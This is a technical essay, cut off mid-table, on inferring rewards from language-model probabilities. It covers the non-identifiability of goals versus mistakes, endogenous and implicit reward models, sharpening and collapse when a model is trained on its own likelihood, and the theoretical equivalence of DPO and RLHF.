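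Normalisation can't determine V, because the shift described earlier, which adds the same number to every logit after a text, changes V but not the normalised probabilities. Chen and colleagues' formula for the training gradient contains only the difference between the model's probabilities and the data's, so training doesn't favour the original logits over the shifted ones. A trained network yields one particular reward, since its logits are definite numbers, but another network with identical probabilities can yield a different one.

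Likelihood training doesn't minimise the size of the reward. Adding that requirement would give a unique answer, but the answer would depend on how size is measured. For the 70/30 choice, the compatible rewards are the two log-frequencies plus any shared constant. The smallest such reward is 0.42 for A and −0.42 for B if both answers count equally, but 0.25 and −0.59 if each counts in proportion to its frequency. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to select a single reward. They describe this as picking one representative from a class of compatible rewards, and say that the ambiguity remains without such a criterion.

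Chen and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the claim that the original logits contain a unique reward. The potential they add to the endogenous reward contains V with the opposite sign, so V cancels, leaving the log-probability plus a term for agreement with the consensus. They also discard solutions that fail a correctness check. Improved accuracy in mathematics therefore can't show that the claim is true.

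### Goals and mistakes

So far we have assumed that writers are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often. Without this assumption, the ambiguity is much worse. Suppose a tenant writes an insulting letter to a landlord and the heating stays broken. The tenant may have wanted to vent, and succeeded, or may have wanted the heating fixed and chosen a bad way to ask, and we can't tell which from the letter.

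Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so further observation can't help.

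For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

One of the alternatives pairs the reward −R with a planner −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. This pair produces p(R), the original policy. If p is rational, −p is anti-rational and always picks the worst option by the reward it is given. A person who competently pursues R therefore behaves the same in every situation as a person who wants −R but competently acts against that wish.

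The same constructions account for the 70/30 split:

| What the writers want | How they choose | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A, by 0.85 | Noisily rational, λ = 1 | 70% |
| A, by 8.5 | Noisily rational, λ = 10 | 70% |
| B, by 0.85 | Noisily anti-rational, λ = 1 | 70% |
| Neither | Fixed habit of writing A 70% of the time | 70% |

If we only want to predict what people will write, it doesn't matter which row is true. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, compares the rows to two physical theories that always predict the same observations. No data can change the theories' relative probability, and either will do for making predictions. But which row is true does matter for an assistant that tries to give people what they want, because the first and third rows call for opposite actions.

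Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how badly such an assistant could do. Whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest shortfall possible. To see why, take any reward R and let D be the gap between the best and worst achievable scores under R. The assistant's shortfall under R is the distance between its score and the best score, and its shortfall under −R is the distance between its score and the worst. These add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

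### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that people are anti-rational sounds needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

Applying a planner p to a reward R gives the policy, so no pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum because a short program can build them from the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, so under this pair the person never makes a mistake. The pair (−p, −R) is nearly as simple as (p, R), since it adds only two minus signs.

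These results hold up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and even a small constant can matter. The usual simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for every extra bit of program, so a theory whose program is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. Simplicity could therefore strongly favour the rational reading over its mirror image, or just as easily the reverse. A program that finds the largest value is about as long as one that finds the smallest, and the theorem doesn't establish which pair is shorter.

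Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of human goals is much more complex than the absurd ones. If so, favouring simpler accounts would lead away from the truth. Their main reason is that a sensible account must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how much of each price reflected preference and how much reflected bias. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake. In a study of choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If such judgements depend on who is making them, they contain information that is absent from the behaviour.

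Yet people infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and their theorem implies that nobody can learn them from observation alone.

Text has one advantage over taxi routes because people can write about their goals. A chess player may write, "I wanted to win, but I missed the fork." Writing this sentence is also behaviour, and a planner that makes people misreport their aims would explain it equally well. But few people would object to assuming that writers usually mean what they say about themselves. Under that assumption, we can use the sentence to distinguish the player's goal from a mistake, which we couldn't do from the moves alone.

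### The wrong model of mistakes

Applied work avoids the theorem by assuming a planner in advance, nearly always a noisily rational one. The inferred reward is only as reliable as this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the assumption can fail because human errors are systematic, and a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

Suppose writers prefer B to A by 1, with λ = 1. If they were noisily rational, they would write B 73% of the time. But 60% of the time they are in a hurry and write the first phrase that comes to mind, which is always A, so they write B only 0.4 × 73% ≈ 29% of the time. An analyst who assumes noisy rationality concludes that they prefer A by 0.88. More data makes the analyst more confident in this wrong estimate, because its standard error falls from about 0.22 with 100 examples to about 0.02 with 10,000.

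Using the wrong λ does less harm if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere, because every reward is then too large or too small by that factor and the ranking survives. The ranking can change if people are more careful about some things than others. Suppose λ is 0.5 in medical writing and 2 in casual chat, and the analyst assumes 1 for both. Preferences learned from medical writing then look twice as strong as they are, and preferences learned from chat look half as strong. If one answer is better than its rival by 1 in accuracy and worse by 1.5 in politeness, people prefer the rival by 0.5. But if the analyst learned the value of accuracy from medical texts and the value of politeness from chats, the estimate favours the first answer by 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

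In the hurried-writer example, a language model could match the writers' frequencies exactly, and the inferred preference would still have the wrong sign. A low loss on held-out text therefore can't rule out this error.

### A corpus has many authors

All the results so far concern one agent with one reward, whereas a pretraining corpus has a huge number of authors. Suppose half of them choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose B 90% of the time. The corpus is split 50/50, so the recovered reward is the same for A and B. That reward fits a writer who is indifferent between the two, although every author has a clear preference, with a reward difference of 2.2 in units where λ = 1.

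The recovered reward also depends on who writes most. If writers who choose A 90% of the time publish three times as much as writers who choose it 10% of the time, A's share is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. The familiar 70/30 split can therefore come from two equally large groups with opposite and equally strong preferences.

The reward recovered from pooled text can differ from both the majority's preference and the average of the individual authors' rewards. Suppose 60% of authors choose A 55% of the time, the other 40% choose B 95% of the time, and all write the same amount. Most authors prefer A, but B makes up 65% of the corpus, so the recovered reward is 0.62 higher for B. The average of the individual authors' rewards is 1.06 higher for B.

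A language model can do better than this within a long document, because the earlier text gives clues about the author. Return to the two equal groups, and suppose each author makes the same kind of choice twice, independently:

| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who favour A | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Authors who favour B | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Whole corpus | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |

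After one A, a model that has learned the corpus gives another A a probability of 82%, much closer to the 90% for a writer who favours A. But if we read the bottom row as the behaviour of one agent, that agent appears to value consistency. It likes two As and two Bs equally, and prefers either to one of each by 1.5. None of the writers values consistency or ranks the four combinations in this order.

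### Observing several people

We can narrow the ambiguity, but this requires extra data. Cao and colleagues show that the reward can become unique up to a constant if we observe behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments. The discount rate is how much less an agent cares about rewards that come later. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for uniqueness. It uses a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount rates of two experts who share a reward. If there are n states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it supplies that many independent equations.

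Adding a token to a text has the same result for everyone, so writers can differ only in their discount rate, not in their environment. For this case, Rolland and colleagues give a simpler condition, which requires n − 1 independent differences between the states that different actions lead to, where n is the number of states. If a writer can end an answer at any point, and ending it always leads to the same finished state, the texts that follow one prompt supply n − 2 differences, one too few to meet the condition.

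In principle, one could work out the credit for single tokens by comparing a patient and an impatient writer with the same reward, because every writer can stop. The two will differ in how readily they end an answer at a given point. Together with their different choices of the next token, this shows how much of a token's appeal lies in what can follow it. The constant for the prompt would still be undetermined, even with more writers. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough when the state includes something that changes independently of what the agent does, such as the weather or a stock price. A prompt is an extreme case, since it stays the same whatever the writer adds.

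In practice, nobody has two groups of writers known to share the same goals and differ only in patience, let alone a measurement of each group's patience.

### Adding assumptions

A more practical approach is to limit the form of the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward built from a few chosen features is easier to identify than one that can take any value, and its weights are easier to interpret. For rewards of this kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Enough data can identify every combination of features except those equivalent to potential shaping.

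However, someone has to choose the features. Miles of motorway and left turns were natural choices for taxi drivers, but there is no comparable list for everything people write. If the list leaves out something that matters, the estimate still converges to the best-fitting reward those features can express, but this may not be the writers' reward.

All these results also assume that the experts are noisily optimal, so they don't help to separate goals from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that observing people in more environments doesn't help with that either. A model of particular biases can help. They describe work that infers people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning or a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, but this requires knowing which biases to look for. Another approach they mention starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it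 to fit the behaviour, which requires that people be nearly rational.

### Knowing the authors, or asking them

Knowing who wrote each text would help with the mixture of authors, since one could then fit a reward to each person or group, but a name on each text isn't enough. If every author makes a given choice only once, indifferent people and two equal, opposing camps both produce a 50/50 split. Two choices per author are enough to distinguish them. Indifferent authors would produce each of the four combinations 25% of the time, while camps that each choose their preferred option 90% of the time would produce them 41%, 9%, 9% and 41% of the time. Such data exist for people who return repeatedly to the same questions, but using them requires assuming that their goals didn't change in between. Combining the separate rewards into one also requires deciding how much weight each person should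 get, which can't be determined from data.

The remaining option is to ask people which of two answers they prefer, as RLHF does. This would correct the error about the hurried writers if they recognise B as better when they see both phrases side by side. This method assumes that people can judge what they want, which is often more plausible than assuming that they write what they want, particularly when judging is easier than writing.

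But stating a preference is also behaviour, and it has its own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people report their own values. Asking people what they prefer also doesn't solve the problem that a corpus has many authors with different preferences. If half the respondents prefer A and half prefer B, a single reward model fitted to their pooled answers will score the two equally, as the reward recovered from the corpus does.

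## How well does a recovered reward work as a judge and as a training signal?

A reward recovered from text can be useful even if it reveals little about what the writers wanted. It works as a judge if it gives the better of two answers the higher score, and as a training signal if training on it produces a better model. Several groups have tested the endogenous reward, which is computed from a language model's own logits, in both roles.

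### Picking the better of two answers

Li and colleagues took the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. Guessing would score 50%. They compared it with three ways of prompting the same model to act as a judge, and with reward models that other groups had trained:

| | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Reported average |
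|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Prompted judge: probability of "Yes, correct" | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |
| Prompted judge: compares both answers | 55.1% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 61.4% |
| Prompted judge: rates one answer at a time | 42.7% | 29.8% | 15.5% | 75.5% | 44.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
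| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 87.5% | 69.5% |

The endogenous reward matches a trained reward model without extra training, which is impressive, but its lead of 0.1 points is not meaningful. Its four domain scores average about 71.5%, not the reported 70.2%, while the trained models' domain scores do average to their reported figures, so the averages may not have been calculated in the same way. The prompted judges are also weak baselines. A score of 15.5% on a two-way choice is far worse than guessing, probably because ties counted as errors.

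The endogenous reward's average performance combines good results on chat and safety with results only slightly better than chance on maths and code, where the trained models also do poorly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, notes that the derivation assumes near-optimal demonstrations. The survey does not test this assumption, which is hard to defend for all the code and maths on the internet.

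RM-Bench also sorts its pairs by difficulty. In the easy pairs the better answer has the more polished style, and in the hard pairs the worse one does. The endogenous reward got 86.9% of the easy pairs right and 49.4% of the hard ones. A plain sum of log-probabilities should do better on the hard pairs, because it penalises long answers and the polished answers are longer. The endogenous reward may differ because Li and colleagues used a discount of 0.95 per token in most of their experiments. This discount puts half of the total weight on an answer's first 14 tokens and 95% on the first 59, so the score depends mostly on how an answer begins.

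The choice of model is a more serious problem. The claim is that next-token prediction alone leaves a reward in the logits, but Alibaba also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human preferences. As the DPO formula shows, preference training adds a multiple of the preference reward to the model's log-probabilities, so one would expect it to produce high scores on chat and safety. The experiment cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of pretraining. Running the same test on the base model would have helped.

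Two further tests asked whether instructions can change the reward. Multifaceted-Bench contains thousands of individual preferences, and the endogenous reward agreed with 59.3% of its comparisons, against 56.9% for the best prompted judge. The other test used answers suited to four domains, with a system prompt describing each domain:

| Prompt used to compute the reward | Academic pairs | Business pairs | Literature and art pairs | Entertainment pairs |
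|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9% | 67.2% | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Business | 65.1% | 69.2% | 51.4% | 51.2% |
| Literature and art | 32.0% | 32.9% | 63.0% | 36.1% |
| Entertainment | 30.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 72.1% |

Each prompt works best on its own domain, so Li and colleagues conclude that the reward is a judge that users can steer. But academic prose is more probable after a prompt that asks for it, so a likelihood score should pass this test whether or not it can recognise good academic prose.

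### Implicit rewards and surface wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two nearly identical kinds of reward model in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* Both start from the same language model and train on the same human preference pairs with the same loss. The explicit kind computes its score by multiplying the network's internal representation of the whole answer by a learned vector. The implicit kind computes its score with DPO's formula, β log(π/π_ref).

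Earlier work had found that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse. One proposed explanation was that raising an answer's reward also makes the model more likely to write it, and writing a correct answer can be much harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues show that this explanation is wrong, because the reward depends only on the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. If correct answers start with a total probability of 10⁻¹² and training makes them 150 times as likely, their reward rises clearly above that of other answers, but the model still almost never writes one.

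An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. With Pythia-1B, a small open model, the implicit reward model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit one. The language model behind the implicit reward did not generate any correct cycles.

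Their own explanation is that implicit rewards are tied to particular tokens. Suppose every answer is one token long and only the network's output layer is trained. The difference in implicit reward between two answers is

β[(z₁ − z₂) − (z₁ − z₂ before training)],

where z₁ and z₂ are the two tokens' logits. The softmax denominator has cancelled. Training on a pair therefore changes the output weights of those two tokens and no others. Two tokens that never appear in the training pairs keep their old weights, so their rewards stay equal and the model can only guess between them. An explicit reward model uses one vector for all answers. If it learns to reward "yes", it will also reward "certainly", provided the network represents the two similarly.

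With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than guessing. Making one phrase more probable takes probability away from others that would fit in the same place, which are often its synonyms. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement with a statement above disagreement, using four phrasings of each. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2% of the time.

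The effect is smaller with realistic data. These are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
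| Maths | Maths answers from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did better than explicit ones when moved from chat to maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this to future work. In the other change of domain, both kinds performed at chance level.

All these models learned from preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about a reward recovered from likelihood training. Pretraining exposes a model to many wordings of the same idea, which should make the problem of unseen tokens less severe. But the gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model and scored answers by log π alone, which scores one specific wording. The endogenous reward ranks answers the same way.

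### Training a model on its own likelihood

Suppose we freeze a language model π, use log π(y) as the reward, and train a copy to maximise it. This is the 70/30 example again, with the model's probabilities in place of the data's frequencies. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest probability under π. With a bonus of weight 1, the best policy is π itself, so training leaves the copy unchanged.

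Developers usually use a KL penalty towards the original model instead of an entropy bonus. With a penalty weight of β, the optimum is proportional to

π(y) × exp(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β).

The exponent is greater than one for every β, so this setup always sharpens the model, making likely answers more likely and unlikely ones less likely. At β = 0.01, the weight Li and colleagues used, the exponent is 101. If training reached the optimum, a 51/49 split between two answers would become roughly 98/2.

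Sharpening adds no information, but it can raise accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% each, squaring and renormalising the probabilities raises the right answer to 57%. Sharpening completely, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, raises it to 100%. If the most likely answer is wrong, complete sharpening lowers accuracy to zero. Sampling at a lower temperature has a similar effect without training. A method must use something else, such as a second model to compare with, to do better than sharpening.

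Li and colleagues nevertheless prove a bound that seems to favour training on the endogenous reward. It rests on the same assumptions as their bound on preferences, with ε again the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token. Over H tokens, the answer that the recovered reward ranks highest can be at most 2αHε worse than the best one. The guarantee for the original model is weaker because its probability for a whole answer can be wrong by a factor of e^(Hε), or about 1 + Hε when Hε is small. Since an answer's reward can be as high as H, the model's expected reward can fall short of the writers' by about H²ε.

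These are both upper bounds on the loss, so a lower bound of this kind does not prove a lower loss. The theorem also measures reward without the entropy bonus. Even if ε were zero and the model copied the writers perfectly, a policy that always gave the most likely answer would score at least as well as the writers, because more likely answers are assumed to be better.

Li and colleagues add that repeating the process gives no further improvement, because the trained policy is already optimal for its own reward. That holds if training reaches the optimum without a KL penalty. If each round instead penalises KL divergence from the latest model, a second round would again raise the probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β.

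In their experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0% | 20.4% |
| AMC | 42.3% | 49.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| Minerva | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| Average | 33.0% | 38.8% |

They describe these results as initial. Much of the gain may come from better presentation. In the example they print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. The starting scores also depend heavily on the test setup. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, measured the same model at 46.0% on MATH-500 before training. The two pre-training measurements differ by 17 points, about four times the gain from training.

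### Adding a half-trained reference

*Beyond Imitation* provides a cleaner test, because it starts from base models and uses no preference data. Its method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, first fine-tunes a model on 100,000 prompts with example answers from the Open-Orca dataset. It then continues with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, scoring each token by log π_SFT − log π_ref, where π_ref is the copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the SFT model, with ties counting as half a win. The three figures in each cell are win rates on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA, three sets of prompts:

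| Base model | With the half-trained reference | Without it (log π_SFT only) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6%, 62.5%, 62.7% | 49.8%, 46.4%, 46.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3%, 55.2%, 59.8% | 46.6%, 44.9%, 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0%, 60.7%, 59.3% | 44.5%, 40.3%, 42.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7%, 58.9%, 66.8% | 50.6%, 48.1%, 48.8% |

The right-hand column shows results for the reward recovered from an SFT model using the paper's theory. Training on this reward made the models worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. All four models also scored lower than their SFT versions on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations. The improvement comes from the reference model, which the theory does not require.

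To see what the ratio favours, add a KL penalty of weight c towards the SFT model. The optimal policy is proportional to

π_SFT(y) × (π_SFT(y)/π_ref(y))^(1/c).

With a small c, the optimum puts most of its probability on the answer whose probability grew by the largest factor in the second half of fine-tuning, even if that answer is still rare. Suppose three answers go from 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% at the halfway point to 70%, 29% and 1% at the end. The third has grown tenfold and the first by a sixth. The optimum gives them 72%, 19% and 9% at c = 1, but at c = 0.25 it gives the third about 99%.

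The ratio also removes the bias towards short answers, and may even reverse it. The average reward for a token drawn from the SFT model is

Σ π_SFT(a|s) log(π_SFT(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)),

which is a KL divergence and therefore never negative. On average, then, writing more costs nothing and may pay, which could push answers towards greater length.

Some other results are harder to explain with the theory. Restoring the V terms lowered the AlpacaEval win rate on every model, from 61.0% to 53.9% on Mistral, although it should not change the average gradient. The terms only shift the return by an amount that does not depend on the next token. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer, which does not change each answer's total, lowered Mistral's win rate to 46.6%. Both changes make the gradient estimate noisier, so much of the method's success may come from low noise rather than a better reward.

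A copy of the model saved about halfway through fine-tuning worked best as the reference. Earlier copies gave large, noisy rewards, and later ones were too similar to the final model to give much of a signal. Win rates were highest with no discount on later tokens, whereas Li and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95. On the LIMA prompts, the trained model beat the SFT model at every sampling temperature tested, which suggests that training did more than sharpen the output distribution, as lowering the temperature would.

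### Triviality bias

Wang and colleagues studied what likelihood rewards do to longer writing. They prove the collapse described above for a single token and call its practical effect triviality bias, in which a model drifts towards common, formulaic phrases. Their correction adds a second term to each token's reward:

log π_s + k(1 − π_s)² log(π_s/π_b).

Here π_s is the token's probability under a model fine-tuned on good writing, π_b is its probability under the same model before fine-tuning, and k is 3. The factor (1 − π_s)² makes the correction very small for tokens that are almost certain. A token that fine-tuning moved from 80% to 90% gets a reward of −0.10, nearly the same as without the correction. A token that moved from 10% to 30% gets 0.41 instead of −1.20. A less predictable word can therefore get a higher reward, as long as it is typical of the good writing.

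The correction does not remove the cause of the collapse. The reward is still fixed, so without an entropy bonus or a penalty, its optimum is a single output, though a different one from the uncorrected reward's. In the experiments, entropy fell under both rewards, but more slowly under the corrected one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of a set of 20,000 writing samples and used the other half for reinforcement learning. The likelihood reward here is the average log-probability per token, which avoids the direct penalty on length. The WritingBench column averages its six subject areas:

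| | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative text | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 57.7 |
| After SFT | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 68.0 |
| Then likelihood reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 70.0 |
| Or corrected reward | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 71.5 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement in three of the four columns. The likelihood reward added a little more on three tests but lowered the score for creative text. It had a similar effect on DeepWriter-8B, a model already specialised in writing. That model's score for literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 69.6 with the likelihood reward and rose to 74.2 with the correction.

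On mathematics, the average scores over six benchmarks were:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 44.1% | 30.9% |
| Then likelihood reward | 48.9% | 31.9% |
| Or corrected reward | 50.2% | 33.6% |

Wang and colleagues describe the method as free of external supervision, but during reinforcement learning they add the dataset's own answer to each group of eight sampled ones. Leaving it out lowered the score on open questions from 81.1 to 78.2 and changed the other scores by at most 1.2 points, so the gains don't depend mainly on that answer.

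Using the correction without log π_s lowered the LongBench-Write score to 76.2, well below SFT. Dense-Path REINFORCE succeeds with a ratio alone, but its ratio uses a different reference. Wang and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the model before any fine-tuning, and *Beyond Imitation* found that references from too early in training worked badly.

### Language models marking language models

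Nearly all the evidence on writing and instruction following comes from language models acting as judges. *Beyond Imitation* used GPT-4o to compare answers. Wang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score two of their three writing benchmarks and GPT-4o to score the third, and they acknowledge that this may introduce bias.

Training did not use the judges, so the models could not learn the judges' weaknesses directly. That makes these results more credible than a score the model was trained to maximise. But the judges and the reward models learned from similar text and may favour the same phrasing, and a raw win rate cannot distinguish better answers from longer ones. Length is a concern here because Dense-Path REINFORCE may favour longer answers. Human ratings or length-adjusted win rates would be more convincing.

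To test the reward itself, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o pick the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The likelihood reward averaged −1.11 on these sentences and −1.08 on the others, so it rated the judges' choices slightly lower. The corrected reward reversed the order, averaging −0.80 on the judges' choices and −0.93 on the others. Wang and colleagues then took the highest-scoring sentences in each text, as many as the judges had picked. These included 20.7% of the judges' choices under the likelihood reward and 35.8% under the corrected reward. In one story printed in the paper, the judges picked 5 of 19 lines, so random selection would have found about 26% of their choices.

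The mathematics scores don't depend on a judge, and they support a more modest conclusion. Training on either reward improved on SFT, but the correction added only 1.3 points on one model and 1.7 on the other. On MATH-500, the Qwen model scored slightly lower with the correction (86.4%) than when trained on likelihood alone (87.0%).

### How long the gains last

The methods above keep the reward model frozen. Many others calculate the reward from the model in training, so that it changes at every step. If the reward is the current model's own log-probability, the policy gradient is

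Σ p(y) log p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) log p(y) = −∇H(p),

where the middle step uses the fact that the probabilities always sum to one. The training is therefore nothing but entropy minimisation. Adding an entropy bonus of weight λ gives a total push of (λ − 1)∇H. Below λ = 1 the model collapses onto one answer, above it the model spreads out towards random text, and at exactly 1 it doesn't move.

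*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies several rewards of this kind, including average log-probability and agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. For the majority reward, it shows that each full update with penalty weight β multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three updates, whether or not it is correct.

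He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned four settings for each of five rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. The most stable one collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

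The form of the reward determined how the models failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. Rewarding the average log-probability per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The majority reward declined more gradually.

To see whether such training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases it only became more confident in the answer it started with. Two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. Training on problems where the model's most confident answer was usually wrong could still fix its answers to other problems. Training on small datasets also avoided the collapse, so He and colleagues recommend these rewards for brief adaptation to a particular set of questions.

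The same rise and fall occurs in programming. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. With rewards from real test cases, the model solved 15.4% of LiveCodeBench problems at step 100. It solved 16.6% at step 30 when rewarded for low uncertainty about each token, and 15.1% at step 50 with average log-probability as the reward, but neither score improved after that. With a third confidence reward, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

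By step 100, answers from the models trained on confidence had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained on test cases still wrote about 5,300. The confidence-trained models had also become more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, which made their confidence less useful for distinguishing the two. Jin and colleagues also tried switching to test cases partway through training. After 40 further steps, a model switched at step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as one trained on test cases from the start. Models switched at steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%.

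Frozen rewards may stay useful for longer because sharpening does not change them. Wang and colleagues still reported gains after 1,000 updates on writing, but nobody has compared frozen and changing rewards over equally long runs.

A bonus for exploration can prevent the collapse if it is large enough. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and earned a reward when its own samples agreed. In a test of two bonus sizes, every run collapsed with the smaller bonus and none did with the larger. Collapse here mostly meant giving the same letter for every question. Once the model had collapsed, a bonus large enough to have prevented it was not enough to reverse it.

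## If the two kinds of training are equivalent on paper, why do they produce different models?

DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, while RLHF first trains a reward model on those pairs and then uses it to train the language model. RLHF usually produces better models, even though Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it ought to have no advantage. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from, and it may lose some. Sampling new answers from the language model adds no human judgements either.

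### The equivalence theorem

Both methods maximise the likelihood of people's choices rather than of a text. In RLHF, the probability that people prefer y to y′ depends on r(y) − r(y′). Two-stage training first searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable, then for the policy that maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus of weight 1. As before, that policy is proportional to exp(r(y)). Direct training replaces r(y) with log p(y) and searches directly for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable.

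Suppose people prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons. The reward model fits this by scoring A higher by log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, and the policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives A 70% of the time. Direct training is optimised by a policy with log p(A) − log p(B) = log(7/3), which is the same policy.

Swamy and colleagues prove that this always happens if both stages reach their exact optimum and the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the language model's log-probabilities. The best reward is then log p, where p is the policy that direct training would have found, and taking the exponential returns p. The theorem holds for any amount of data, so with few comparisons both methods make the same mistakes. If training includes a KL penalty towards a reference model, the proof also requires that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies.

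A similar result holds for demonstrations. SPIN trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers. A variant of SPIN with a linear loss has the same average update as SFT, because the two differ only by the average of ∇ log p over the model's own samples, which is always zero.

### Two-stage training wins anyway

The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* come close to the conditions of the theorem. The task was to summarise posts, and the reward model and the language model started from the same network. Both methods used DPO's loss. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries with ones that people had written. These are the win rates:

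| | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
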